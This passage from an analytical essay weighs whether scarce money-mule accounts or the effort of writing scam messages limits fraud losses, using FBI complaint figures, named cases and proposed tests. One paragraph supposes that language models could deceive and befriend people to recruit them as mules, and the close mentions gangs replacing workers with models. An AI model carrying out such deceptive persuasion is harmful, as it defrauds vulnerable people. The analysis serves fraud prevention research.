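Individual cases also suggest that usable accounts for receiving stolen money are scarce. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer wired more than $1.3 million to an account controlled by scammers, and the FBI had the account frozen. In April, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the bank recalled the money. A gang with plenty of accounts would probably not have risked $6 million on one that had already been frozen, though it may not have known about the freeze. The FBI also describes account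 takeovers in which criminals send 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks, which makes the money harder to freeze but uses up many accounts.

Some criminals avoid banks altogether by sending couriers to collect gold at victims' doors, which exposes the gangs to arrest. These scams cost people $311.8 million across about 725 complaints in 2025, an average of about $430,000 each. The gangs would have little reason to take that risk if moving so much money through a bank were easy.

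Scripted Sparrow, a business email compromise (BEC) gang, has numerous mules in the United States and Canada, according to the APWG. Many other gangs could copy its fake coaching invoices, but few could copy its large network of mule accounts. It also sends millions of emails a month, so it's unclear how much of its success comes from the mules and how much from volume.

### Why the bottleneck may be loosening

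The case for a mule shortage is strongest for bank payments, but much of the money no longer moves through banks. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and cryptocurrency investment fraud alone accounted for $7.2 billion. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment to a scammer's wallet, so the scammer doesn't need a mule to collect it, though turning large sums into ordinary money still takes launderers.

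US refund rules protect people from transfers they didn't authorise, but in business email compromise (BEC) and investment fraud, victims send the money themselves. That gives the criminal more time, because nobody complains until the victim realises that the payee never changed banks or that the investment was fake.

Language models can also help recruit mules. The account owner in the Missouri case was also a scam victim, whom criminals had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. Persuading someone to do that requires deceiving them with words. Crane Authentication reported more job scams in the second quarter of 2026, and fake jobs that consist of receiving and forwarding payments are an old way to find mules. If a model can befriend lonely people cheaply, it can presumably befriend future mules too. In that case, mules are scarce partly because of the work needed to persuade them, which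 models could do.

The bottleneck argument therefore probably holds well for BEC and stolen bank passwords, but much less well for investment fraud. Investment fraud losses have grown much faster in the FBI's figures, which is consistent with this difference but equally consistent with easily generated text driving the growth.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

The clearest test would compare crimes that differ in only one of the two respects. Romance fraud, like investment fraud, takes weeks of conversation, but the victim often pays by bank transfer or gift card. If easily generated text is the main factor, romance fraud should be growing about as fast as investment fraud. According to the FBI, romance losses rose by 42 percent between 2023 and 2025, while investment losses rose by 89 percent and losses from all crimes by 67 percent. This is modest evidence for the bottleneck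 view. It is weaker because a romance that ends in a fake investment may count as investment fraud, and some romance victims also pay in cryptocurrency.

Generated text could also raise or lower the average loss. If it makes conversation cheaper, gangs can profitably pursue people with less money, so the number of victims should rise and the average loss should fall. But a gang with more victims than it can collect from should concentrate on the richest, which would raise the average loss. Between 2023 and 2025, investment fraud complaints rose by 84 percent, while the average loss rose only from about $115,000 to $119,000. Neither effect on the average loss is visible, though IC3 would miss much of a shift towards smaller thefts.

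Prices on criminal markets would be better evidence if researchers tracked them consistently. If models make phishing more productive and money mules remain scarce, stolen passwords should get cheaper while mules' commissions rise. If writing was the limit, the total amount stolen should rise without any change in what mules charge. Banks could help by publishing how many mule accounts they close and how much money passes through each one before they close it.

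Police action provides natural experiments. If police shut down a large mule network and thefts fall while the number of scam emails stays the same, the supply of mule accounts was limiting theft. Raids on scam compounds can test whether gangs still depend on human workers. If a gang loses half its workers but keeps up the same number of conversations, it has replaced them with something, and recovered chat logs could show whether it was a language model.
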